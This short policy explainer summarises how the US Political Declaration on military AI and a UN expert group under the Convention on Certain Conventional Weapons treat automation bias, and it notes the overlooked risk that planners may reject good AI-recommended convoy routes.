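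The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. Nearly 60 countries supported the declaration by October 2024, though it is not legally binding. The training provision covers decision support as well as weapons, but it does not set a standard for showing that the training works.

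A UN expert group has been discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of arms. The group's provisional text of May 2025 called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Because the talks concern autonomous weapons, they would largely not cover software that only recommends routes or targets to a person.

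Kahn and colleagues note that international efforts focus more on automation bias than on the rejection of good advice. Training planners to doubt every recommendation would reduce automation bias, but planners could then reject good routes and send convoys on worse roads.
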